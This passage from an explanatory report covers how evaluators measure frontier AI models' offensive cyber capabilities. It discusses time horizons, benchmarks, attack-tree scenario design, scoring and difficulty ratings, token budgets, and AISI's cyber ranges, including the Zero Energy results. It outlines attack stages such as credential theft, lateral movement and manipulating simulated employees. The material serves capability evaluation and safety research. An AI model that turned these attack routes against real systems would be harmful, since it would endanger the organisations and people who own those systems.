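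Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the limit of the suite. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, AISI could not tell where their reliability would start to fall. Both models were clearly above the earlier trend, but their estimated horizons were very uncertain at the upper end. AISI could not tell whether the results marked a one-off jump or a faster trend, and it does not appear to have published a newer estimate by early October 2026.

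*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI results from April 2026 in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the suite's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. If GPT-5.5 solves nearly all of the longest tasks but fails more than a quarter of its attempts at the expert level, human time is an imperfect measure of what models find difficult. AISI makes the same point about time horizons in general.

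AISI's horizons are better evidence of the rate of progress than of the most a model can achieve, because the token cap and the simple scaffold both hold scores down. AISI knows that the cap of 2.5 million tokens is too low to show what recent models can do, and it allows up to 100 million in its cyber ranges. It keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised a model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

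### Compare the trend with other estimates

Independent studies support AISI's finding of rapid growth, but their absolute horizons differ. Peters combined five sets of tasks in mid-2025 and found that horizons doubled about every five months. The best models in his study had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, while AISI put the figure at over an hour at about the same time. His figure could be lower partly because he limited models to 25 tool calls per challenge and based many of his time estimates on the first solve times of elite teams. When very fast people set the baseline, a task counts as short even if it would take most experts a long time.

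Peters gave each model one attempt per task and estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. Peters (2025) acknowledged both weaknesses in *Extending cyber task horizons* and announced an extension of the work. Models had also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

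A summary of these results, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours after the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. This increase may overstate the effect of the token budget, because rerunning only the failed tasks let the model add successes without risking any it already had.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, which makes it less likely that the jump AISI saw was a quirk of AISI's own tasks. However, Epoch's benchmarks mostly measure how well models build exploits, so the result is weaker evidence about other skills.

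### Replace saturated tasks with real software

Evaluators can make isolated tasks harder by using real software, as Anthropic did with version 147 of the Firefox browser. It gave models crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked them to turn one into a working exploit, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran five trials from each, for a total of 250.

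Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, whichever category it had started from, so the 250 trials were much closer to repeated attempts at a few problems than to 250 separate ones. When Anthropic reran the test without those flaws, Mythos Preview still did best, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on its original result. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had originally focused on the two flaws, which were the most promising, without being able to exploit them. Evaluators should check how models solved their tasks before treating each trial as independent evidence.

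Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real products with no planted weakness. Each challenge specifies the system under attack, the objective, and the starting conditions, such as the agent's access, tools and budget. The agent has to find its own route to the objective, and a flag proves success, as in a CTF challenge.

Irregular also places markers in the system to detect partial progress. On a phone, for example, it installs an app with a distinctive name that should not be accessible from a web browser. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model that has access only to the browser, the model has probably got past a security boundary, even if it never reaches the objective.

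Before testing, Irregular sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, using factors such as how closely experts have already examined the software and how many steps an attack would probably need. In Irregular's mid-2026 assessment, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%). It found previously unknown flaws in widely used database software and in current phones. Irregular reported the flaws to those responsible for the products and published only general descriptions. GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious flaws, so finding them did not represent a new level of capability.

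GPT-6 Astra did much better. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34 of the same 226:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber can clearly distinguish these two models, which Cybench no longer could. But its difficulty bands are a poor predictor of how well the models did. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Irregular acknowledges that its difficulty predictions for individual challenges can be wrong, so it judges a model on the whole suite.

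Using real products also makes comparison over time harder. Sol's score rose from 19 of 197 to 34 of 226, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because Irregular had changed the set of challenges. Even an unchanged set can become easier as people publish flaws in the products. Irregular therefore records a dated snapshot of the benchmark for each evaluation and compares only models tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

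Even if a flaw wasn't planted for the test, someone may already have discovered it. In one challenge, Sol noticed that developers had merged a fix into the software's public code 55 minutes before the test began. The tested version did not yet include the fix, and Sol used the fix as a lead to build a working exploit within hours. This skill is useful to an attacker because many systems go unpatched for much longer than that, but it is different from discovering a flaw that nobody knows about.

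### What isolated tasks measure well

Saturated tasks can still show whether a smaller model has reached a known level or whether a new version has lost an ability. Isolated tasks in general have three advantages over scenarios.

Isolated tasks are cheap enough to repeat. AISI made five attempts at each of its 70 tasks when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. On the tasks that Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. One run of 100 million tokens in a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. For the same money, an evaluator can collect more results from isolated tasks than from cyber range runs and get a steadier average.

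Isolated tasks can also show which skill a model lacks. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in every attempt at network attack simulation and at vulnerability research and exploitation, but in only 52% of attempts at evasion. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Sol averaged 51% on evasion, which suggests that Astra's large gains elsewhere did not carry over to this skill. Small differences on this suite call for caution, however, because Irregular had earlier reported 56% for Sol on evasion and does not explain the change.

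Finally, a fixed suite allows comparison over time. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models. In the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. A model's progress in a range also doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it had lost track of the operation.

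## Build a scenario and rate its difficulty

To tell whether a model lacked a skill or lost track of the operation, an evaluator has to know a scenario's steps, how they depend on one another and how hard each one is. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is a useful example because the firm has described how it designs its scenarios.

### Turn a real incident into a new test

Irregular builds its scenarios in four steps:

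1. Its researchers study real cyber incidents in depth.
2. They extract the attackers' decisions, the constraints on them and the conditions in the network.
3. They formalise these as an attack tree.
4. They build a new simulated environment that resembles a real organisation's systems.

This keeps the decisions that made the original attack difficult but removes details that a model may have read about. For example, if the attackers in a famous incident found a password in an old support ticket, a model that remembers the incident might search the support tickets first. The designers of the new network can put the password somewhere else but keep the choice the attackers faced between searching internal records and attacking the next machine directly.

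Designers can also start from attacks that never became public. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security firm SpecterOps, describes scenarios based on routes that the firm's staff have used in clients' networks. AISI credits the firm with designing and building ranges for AISI's research. These routes are less likely to appear in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot check how closely the scenarios follow them.

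### Draw the attack tree

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the conditions for reaching it. In some places the attacker needs all of the conditions below a point in the tree, and in others any one of them is enough. Here is a small invented tree for stealing a company's records:

- **Goal: copy the protected records.** The attacker needs both A and B.
  - **A: a connection to the records server.** Either of these is enough:
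    - **A1:** control of an accountant's computer
    - **A2:** control of the maintenance server
  - **B: an account that can read the records.** Either of these is enough:
    - **B1:** a password on the accounting team's shared drive, which only the accountant's computer can open
    - **B2:** a password reset from the company's help desk

Two options for A and two for B give three routes rather than four, because B1 depends on A1. An attacker who controls only the maintenance server cannot get the password from the shared drive. In Irregular's trees, each point also has notes on the abilities and the conditions in the environment that it requires. For B2, these might be social engineering (manipulating people) and a help desk that is open at the time.

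The tree helps an evaluator distinguish a bad choice from bad execution. If an agent takes over the maintenance server and then spends the rest of its budget trying to open the shared drive, it has made a bad choice, because it hasn't noticed that this route is closed.

Scenarios can also include false leads, which are rare in CTF challenges. Ghanem points out that much of the exploration in a real attack would bore human competitors, so CTF designers leave it out. He thinks this tedious work is probably one of the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

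CyScenarioBench adds simulated employees, whose communication style and security awareness vary with their role. A model that tries to manipulate them has to invent a believable pretext, keep its story consistent over several exchanges and adapt if an employee becomes suspicious. In some scenarios, it has to extract login details from recordings of simulated meetings. Irregular says the employees' decisions reflect human behaviour observed in security research, but it publishes no comparison with real staff. If the simulated employees are too trusting, a model could complete a scenario using methods that would fail in a real company.

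### Check that the scenario can be completed

A scenario can be impossible to complete even if each of its parts works. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated system for building cyber ranges, gives some figures on how often this happens. It combined 239 known flaws, each of which an AI agent had already exploited in isolation, into chains of three. The attacker has to exploit each flaw to reach the part of the network that contains the next.

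When the researchers combined flaws at random, 88.5% of the resulting networks ran correctly, but their test agent could complete the attack in only 4%. A common obstacle is a flaw that lets an attacker read files when the next step requires running commands. A firewall may also block a connection that the original exploit relied on. When the system checked in advance for known conflicts like these, the agent could complete 60% of the attack chains.

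Even then, checking that the machines and services were running was not enough to show that an attack could be completed. Of 200 candidate networks, 190 passed that check, but the test agent completed the attack in only 120, even with instructions for exploiting each flaw and a second try after some failures. An evaluator who used all 190 would have included 70 scenarios with no known solution and counted every failure on them against the model.

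The final benchmark contains 1,148 networks but only 287 different chains, each built in four network sizes. It may also be easier than the full set of possible networks, because it keeps only those that one agent could complete. When a stronger model tried 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12.

Evaluators can generate far more scenarios automatically than they could build by hand, but the generated ones are somewhat less realistic. Ghanem argues that they tend to lack a coherent story in which, for example, a document in one part of the network reveals how another part works. The chains in *RangeFactory* are also linear, so they don't test the choice between routes. They use publicly known flaws, and a model may have memorized how to exploit some of them.

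### Score a run

Evaluators can score a run by whether the agent reached the goal, by how many steps it completed, or by which milestones it reached, with more credit for harder ones. These scores can differ greatly for the same run. Suppose a scenario has ten steps in four milestones, and an agent completes the first seven steps before it runs out of tokens:

| Milestone | Steps | Weight | Reached? |
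|---|---|---|---|
| Map the network | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Take over a second machine | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Get into the records server | 2 | 4 | No |
| Copy the records out | 1 | 3 | No |

The agent scores 0% for the goal, 70% for steps and 30% for weighted milestones. With equal weights, its milestone score would be 50%, so weighted results depend on the designers' judgement of what is hard.

Suppose another agent finds a way into the records server directly from the first machine, skipping the three steps of the second milestone, and copies the records. It scores 100% for the goal and 80% for weighted milestones, but only 70% for steps, the same as the agent that failed. In a scenario with several routes, evaluators should therefore give partial credit only for conditions that every route must meet.

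Goal completion is the most relevant score for a claim about autonomy. Partial credit is more useful when models rarely finish, because it can show improvement that the completion rate misses. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) uses the term "progress rate" for the fraction of predefined milestones that an agent completes. For The Last Ones, AISI reports both the number of attempts that completed the range and the average number of steps completed.

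Jiang and colleagues also report both completion and partial progress. In their main test, Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four models, completed 55.7% of the attacks and got an average of 64.6% of the way along the chain. When they gave the model only an entry address and an objective, about 15% of its runs reached the goal, another 31% got part of the way, and 54% made no progress. A completion rate alone would count the last two groups equally as failures.

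Scoring also requires a way to check whether the agent reached each milestone. In *RangeFactory*, a program checks for a hidden objective on each vulnerable machine, which is reliable but gives only three milestones per network. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan and Vízner, 2026) instead took checkpoints from published solutions to ten CTF challenges and used an automated process to summarise each agent's log and judge which checkpoints it had reached. The best of the ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. This method can credit much smaller advances, but the judge can make mistakes, and an agent that takes an unpublished route may get less credit than it deserves.

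### Rate difficulty with SOLVE and SOLVE+

A completion rate also means little without some idea of how hard the scenario was. Irregular's first rating system, SOLVE (2025), covers challenges that involve finding flaws in code and writing exploits for them. Evaluators judge how hard it is to analyse the code, find the flaw and develop the exploit, and how much expert knowledge is required. A formula combines these judgements into an overall score, which is usually close to the score for the hardest part.

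Irregular compared SOLVE scores with human results on 16 challenges from a 2023 competition. The scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in the fastest solve time, both measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a good result for a method that doesn't require holding a competition, although the sample is small and a few challenges were clear outliers.

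SOLVE+ (version 0.5, 2026) extends the method to whole scenarios. It covers six capabilities:

- **Vulnerability research:** finding flaws in code.
- **Exploit development:** turning flaws into working exploits.
- **Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance:** finding information about the target and putting it to use.
- **Operational security:** avoiding detection and adapting to defences.
- **Social engineering:** researching and manipulating people.
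- **Planning, orchestration and operational diversity** ("orchestration" for short): dividing the goal into ordered tasks and coordinating different tools and skills.

Irregular leaves out physical actions and ordinary software engineering. Evaluators first divide the scenario into steps, ideally with one main capability each, and then judge how wide and deep a capability each step requires. For reconnaissance, width can mean how much the model has to search, and depth can mean how hard the relevant information is to find.

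To make these judgements more consistent, Irregular divides the six capabilities into 21 sub-capabilities and provides tables explaining the scores. For the scope of reconnaissance, a 0 means that the scenario supplies the target's details. A 5 could mean combining public information with a search of the internal network, and a 10 means that the target is hardened and actively works against reconnaissance. Each capability's score, from 0 to 10, is a weighted average of its sub-capability scores. Evaluators do all of this before they test any model.

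Irregular interprets the scores by the kind of person who could solve the challenge:

| Score | Band | Who could solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top skills |

Scores above 10 are possible, and Irregular suggests thinking of these as work for a team of world-class experts.

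### Combine the scores

Five of the six capabilities receive a score at each step. If those scores are c1 to c5, then:

Step score = ln(e^c1 + e^c2 + e^c3 + e^c4 + e^c5 − 4)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. A capability that the step doesn't need has a score of 0 and contributes e^0 = 1 to the sum. Subtracting 4 ensures that a step with only one non-zero score keeps that score.

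A step might score 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three capabilities. The exponentials of these scores sum to 20.09 + 6.69 + 3 = 29.78. Subtracting 4 gives 25.78, whose natural logarithm is about 3.2. If both nonzero scores were 3.0, the result would be ln(20.09 + 20.09 + 3 − 4), or about 3.7. The hardest capability therefore largely determines the step score.

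The formula for a whole scenario combines the scores of its k steps, s1 to sk, in the same way. Evaluators score orchestration once for the whole scenario, because it concerns how the steps fit together, and add a fifth of that score (O):

Scenario score = O/5 + ln(e^s1 + e^s2 + … + e^sk − (k − 1))

Dividing by 5 limits orchestration's contribution to two points. Irregular describes this as its best current estimate from its own data, which it has not published alongside the formula.

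The ten-step APT29 exercise has a total score of 5.4 and an orchestration score of 4.2. Orchestration contributes 4.2/5 = 0.84 points, so the ten steps together must account for about 4.6. The hardest step is moving to a second machine with stolen credentials, at 3.4, followed by collecting data from the first machine and sending it out, at 3.0. A later round of data collection scores only 0.8, mostly for operational security.

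The scenario as a whole is rated Medium, although no individual step is rated above Easy. The original campaigns may have been harder than this rating suggests, because SOLVE+ does not count the software engineering behind the group's malware.

Irregular recommends reading the scores for individual steps and capabilities alongside the total, because two scenarios with the same total can require very different skills. Irregular warned in an earlier notice about SOLVE+ that the single score may be misleading.

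Irregular also suggests using the difficulty of the steps a model completes to estimate uplift. A model that completes an expert-level step gives its operator expert-level ability. But even an exploit that is very hard to write adds no uplift if a working version is already easy to obtain.

### Test the scale on long scenarios

The formula treats difficulty as a quantity that adds up across steps. In effect, it converts each score s into an amount, e^s − 1, adds the amounts and converts the total back into a score. A step of 3.0 has an amount of about 19 and a step of 6.0 about 402, so the harder step counts for as much as 21 of the easier ones. These are the results for some invented scenarios, before adding orchestration:

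| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| One step of 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten steps of 3.0 | 5.3 |
| One step of 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One step of 7.0 | 7.0 |
| One step of 7.0 and ten of 3.0 | 7.2 |

Ten easy steps, each rated 3.0, are harder than one, but together they score lower than a single step of 6.0. Adding them to a step of 7.0 raises the score by only 0.2. The highest orchestration score would bring the ten steps to 7.3, in the Hard band, but Irregular reserves orchestration contributions close to two points for long operations across many environments and tools.

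This may be about right for people. Someone who can do each of ten easy tasks will usually finish them all given enough time, but someone who lacks the skill for one hard task may never finish it. For models, length could matter more. Even a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete ten independent steps in a row only about 35% of the time. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could perform very difficult individual tasks, but did worse when a task required it to stay logically coherent over a long period.

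The results from *RangeFactory* are more mixed. Jiang and colleagues gave each model the network layout, the vulnerable services, the names of the public flaws and any credentials required:

| Model | Exploited the first flaw | Completed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% |

Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got past the first flaw failed later, but this doesn't show that the length of the attack made later steps harder. Kimi-K3 exploited the first two flaws in 64.2% of runs, which means it passed the second step in 87% of the runs that reached it. It passed the third step at the same rate. These percentages may overstate how well the model handles later steps, since the runs that got past the first flaw may have been on easier networks. Three steps is also a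 short chain compared with the 32 in The Last Ones.

The same study shows that a scenario can become harder for models without extra attack steps. When the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to 50 and the attack stayed the same, every model's completion rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and the models made 51–74% more tool calls. The time limit may explain part of the fall. Runs had a nominal limit of one hour, and for two of the models, the median run in the largest networks lasted at least that long.

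Withholding information had a much larger effect. Without the list of vulnerable services, flaws and credentials, Kimi-K3's completion rate fell from 55.7% to 20.1%, even though it still had the network layout. SOLVE+ would count some of this added difficulty as harder reconnaissance. But the list also named the public flaws, which may have helped the model recall how to exploit them. A scale based on human difficulty doesn't measure that kind of recall.

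None of these results tests SOLVE+ directly, because the researchers did not score their networks with it or have people attempt them. A direct test would keep the hardest step the same, vary the number of easier ones, and compare how quickly success falls for models and for people. When Irregular introduced SOLVE, it acknowledged that difficulty might differ for humans and models.

### The costs of relying on a few private scenarios

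Realistic scenarios take a lot of skilled work to build. Ghanem said in early 2025 that few good ranges existed partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. CyScenarioBench had only 11 scenarios when Irregular used it on GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, so solving one more, even an unusually easy one, would raise a model's score by 9 percentage points.

Rating a scenario's difficulty requires a known solution. Irregular's original system cannot rate a challenge that requires finding a flaw unknown to the rater. SOLVE+ has the same problem with a range like Zero Energy, which has no prepared route to divide into steps. A scenario with several routes also has no single list of steps. If an evaluator rates the intended route and the model finds an easier one, the rating will overstate what the model did.

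Irregular keeps its scenarios and isolated tasks private, so outsiders cannot see whether the simulated employees are credible or whether the attack tree missed a shortcut. They can use Irregular's published tables to rate the public APT29 exercise, but not CyScenarioBench. Irregular has other staff review the scores before it uses a new scenario. This review can catch individual errors but not assumptions that the whole firm shares.

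Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results. It designs the scenarios, rates their difficulty, runs the tests and works with the developers whose models it assesses. It benefits if those developers conclude that older tests are no longer enough. Its ratings may still be right, and it does report weaknesses in both the models and its own methods. But the ratings would be more credible if independent experts scored a sample of the private scenarios under a confidentiality agreement, without knowing how any model had performed on them.

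## Run the scenarios: budgets, repeated attempts and results

Even a well-built scenario gives misleading results if the model has too small a budget or makes too few attempts. AISI's cyber ranges show how much both matter, because the institute has tested many models on the same ranges and publishes the budgets and number of attempts.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The corporate network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. According to The Decoder, the agent in the 32-step attack starts without login credentials and must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database.

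Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The range also includes ordinary IT systems, and a failure on those may not show how well a model would handle the industrial ones.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours. In later posts, AISI estimates about 20 hours. Claims about how many hours of expert work a model has done on this range are therefore rough.

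### How progress depends on the token budget

The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. The person running the model needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only the money for more tokens.

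The researchers describe the growth as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 is a good example. It averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives its average with 100 million as 16. (An increase of 59% from 9.8 would be 15.6, which rounds to the same figure.) A log-linear curve through these two points has the formula:

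Average steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log10(budget / 10 million)

| Token budget | Average steps on this curve | Tokens added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 | – |
| 20 million | 11.7 | 10 million |
| 40 million | 13.5 | 20 million |
| 80 million | 15.4 | 40 million |

Each doubling of the token budget adds about 1.9 steps but requires twice as many additional tokens as the previous doubling. An extra step takes about 5 million tokens when the budget rises from 10 to 20 million, and about 21 million when it rises from 40 to 80 million.

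If the curve continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, at a cost of roughly $32,000 per attempt based on AISI's figure of $85 for 100 million tokens. Nobody has tested whether the curve extends that far, and it probably doesn't, since the steps are not equally hard. The best run in the paper completed 22 steps, but AISI estimated that those would take an expert only 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, so the last ten contain more than half of the work. Switching to a better model proved much cheaper than raising the budget. Only two months after Opus 4.6 came out, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range with at most 100 million tokens.

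Models made much less progress on Cooling Tower. The most recent models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models soon stopped making progress even with extra tokens, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on isolated tasks and found that the recent ones could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

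Small budgets understate what models can do most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although individual tasks vary a lot. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that often succeed with 100 million.

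The same effect changes the time horizons that AISI calculates from isolated tasks. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longer figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend in horizons about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year, which makes progress appear faster.

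### Choose the budget and the scaffold

For The Last Ones, AISI's cap of 100 million tokens covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Much of this goes to reading. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token record before each command would reach the cap after about 1,000 commands. Context compaction shortens the record, but the agent may lose a detail it needs later. A token budget therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes how the scaffold manages the record.

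Evaluators also choose what feedback the model receives during a task. In the cyber tests analysed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the scaffold indicated whether the model had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. The completion signal prevents a model from mistaking an unfinished task for a finished one and stopping early, but it also makes the result weaker evidence that the model can recognise success on its own.

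METR (2026) suggests that the raw score is enough if spending more barely changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if scores keep rising. Scores on AISI's ranges clearly keep rising, so evaluators should publish the whole curve of scores against spending to show what attackers could do with small and large budgets.

The largest token budgets usually have the fewest runs. In the chart AISI published with its first Mythos Preview results, Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five that could continue to 100 million, and GPT-4o had none above 10 million. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs with the full 100 million.

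Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $100 each and three succeed, the cost per success is $333.

Cost per success can help an evaluator choose a budget. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget grows and more runs finish, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that are already stuck. AISI recommends calculating it at several budgets to find where it is lowest. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost an efficient attacker, but a government that wants to know the most a model can do should also test larger budgets.

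Prices also vary widely between models. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. The price of one Opus 4.6 run would buy about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs, but that helps an attacker only if the cheaper model has some chance of finishing. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

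### The first completions, April to July 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. If each completed run counts as 32 steps, Mythos Preview's other seven runs averaged about 18. Leaving out its three best runs makes the comparison with Opus 4.6 a little unfair, but it shows that much of the difference between the models' averages comes from those three. This is easy to see when evaluators publish every run as well as the average.

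Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI did not take the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch reported that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's evaluation, published at the end of April.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No AI model had completed Cooling Tower before. In the same post, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 reported earlier, but did not explain the change.

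By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, the full simulation, according to The Decoder. About three months earlier, no model had solved it.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones.

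Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. According to Help Net Security, which quotes AISI's technical report, the company's corporate, management and research networks each have a separate system of Windows accounts and permissions. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and security software that runs automatically on the machines. No human or AI defenders respond to alerts.

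The agent starts on its own machine, connected to the network but without login credentials for the company's systems. It must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network and prove it by recovering a protected form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective and switched off their safeguards against misuse and their internet access.

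| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run to solve the range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Many headlines used this time, rounded to five hours, but the median run took almost three times as long and is a better guide to what an operator should expect. The fastest time also tends to fall as an evaluator makes more attempts, so it is hard to compare between tests with different numbers of runs.

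The result surprised AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Unlike on its earlier ranges, AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. These behaviors make it less likely that the models succeeded just by working through a list of familiar techniques.

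However, the models also benefited from the configuration mistake in the range's router, mentioned earlier. It let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over any of the company's externally accessible machines. They still had no credentials. AISI's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", a security term for tests that begin with the attacker already inside.

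Zero Energy provides good evidence that both Astra models can get from a position inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive part. Because the fault removes part of the attack from the test, it doesn't show that they could have reached that position by themselves. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the fault doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded and Sol failed. AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and test starting positions both outside and inside it.

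The result is also relevant to OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Zero Energy comes much closer to testing the second Critical condition, which concerns novel end-to-end attacks, than OpenAI's own expert-led assessments do. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Two reasons for caution are the missing first stage and GPT-6 Astra's lack of success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

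AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget or a better scaffold could only help the models, so the claim is reasonable in those respects. It does not hold for the starting position, which made the range easier than AISI had planned.

### Calculate how uncertain a small sample is

Ten or twelve attempts is a small sample, and results on cyber ranges can vary a lot from one run to the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, lists high variance between runs among the weaknesses of current models. Evaluators should therefore publish a confidence interval with each success rate.

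Suppose that a model has the same chance of success, p, in every attempt and that the attempts do not affect one another. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact method of calculating a 95% interval works like this:

1. Find the value of p at which the model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. This is about 7%, the lower end of the interval.
2. Find the value of p at which it would succeed three or fewer times in ten only 2.5% of the time. This is about 65%, the upper end.

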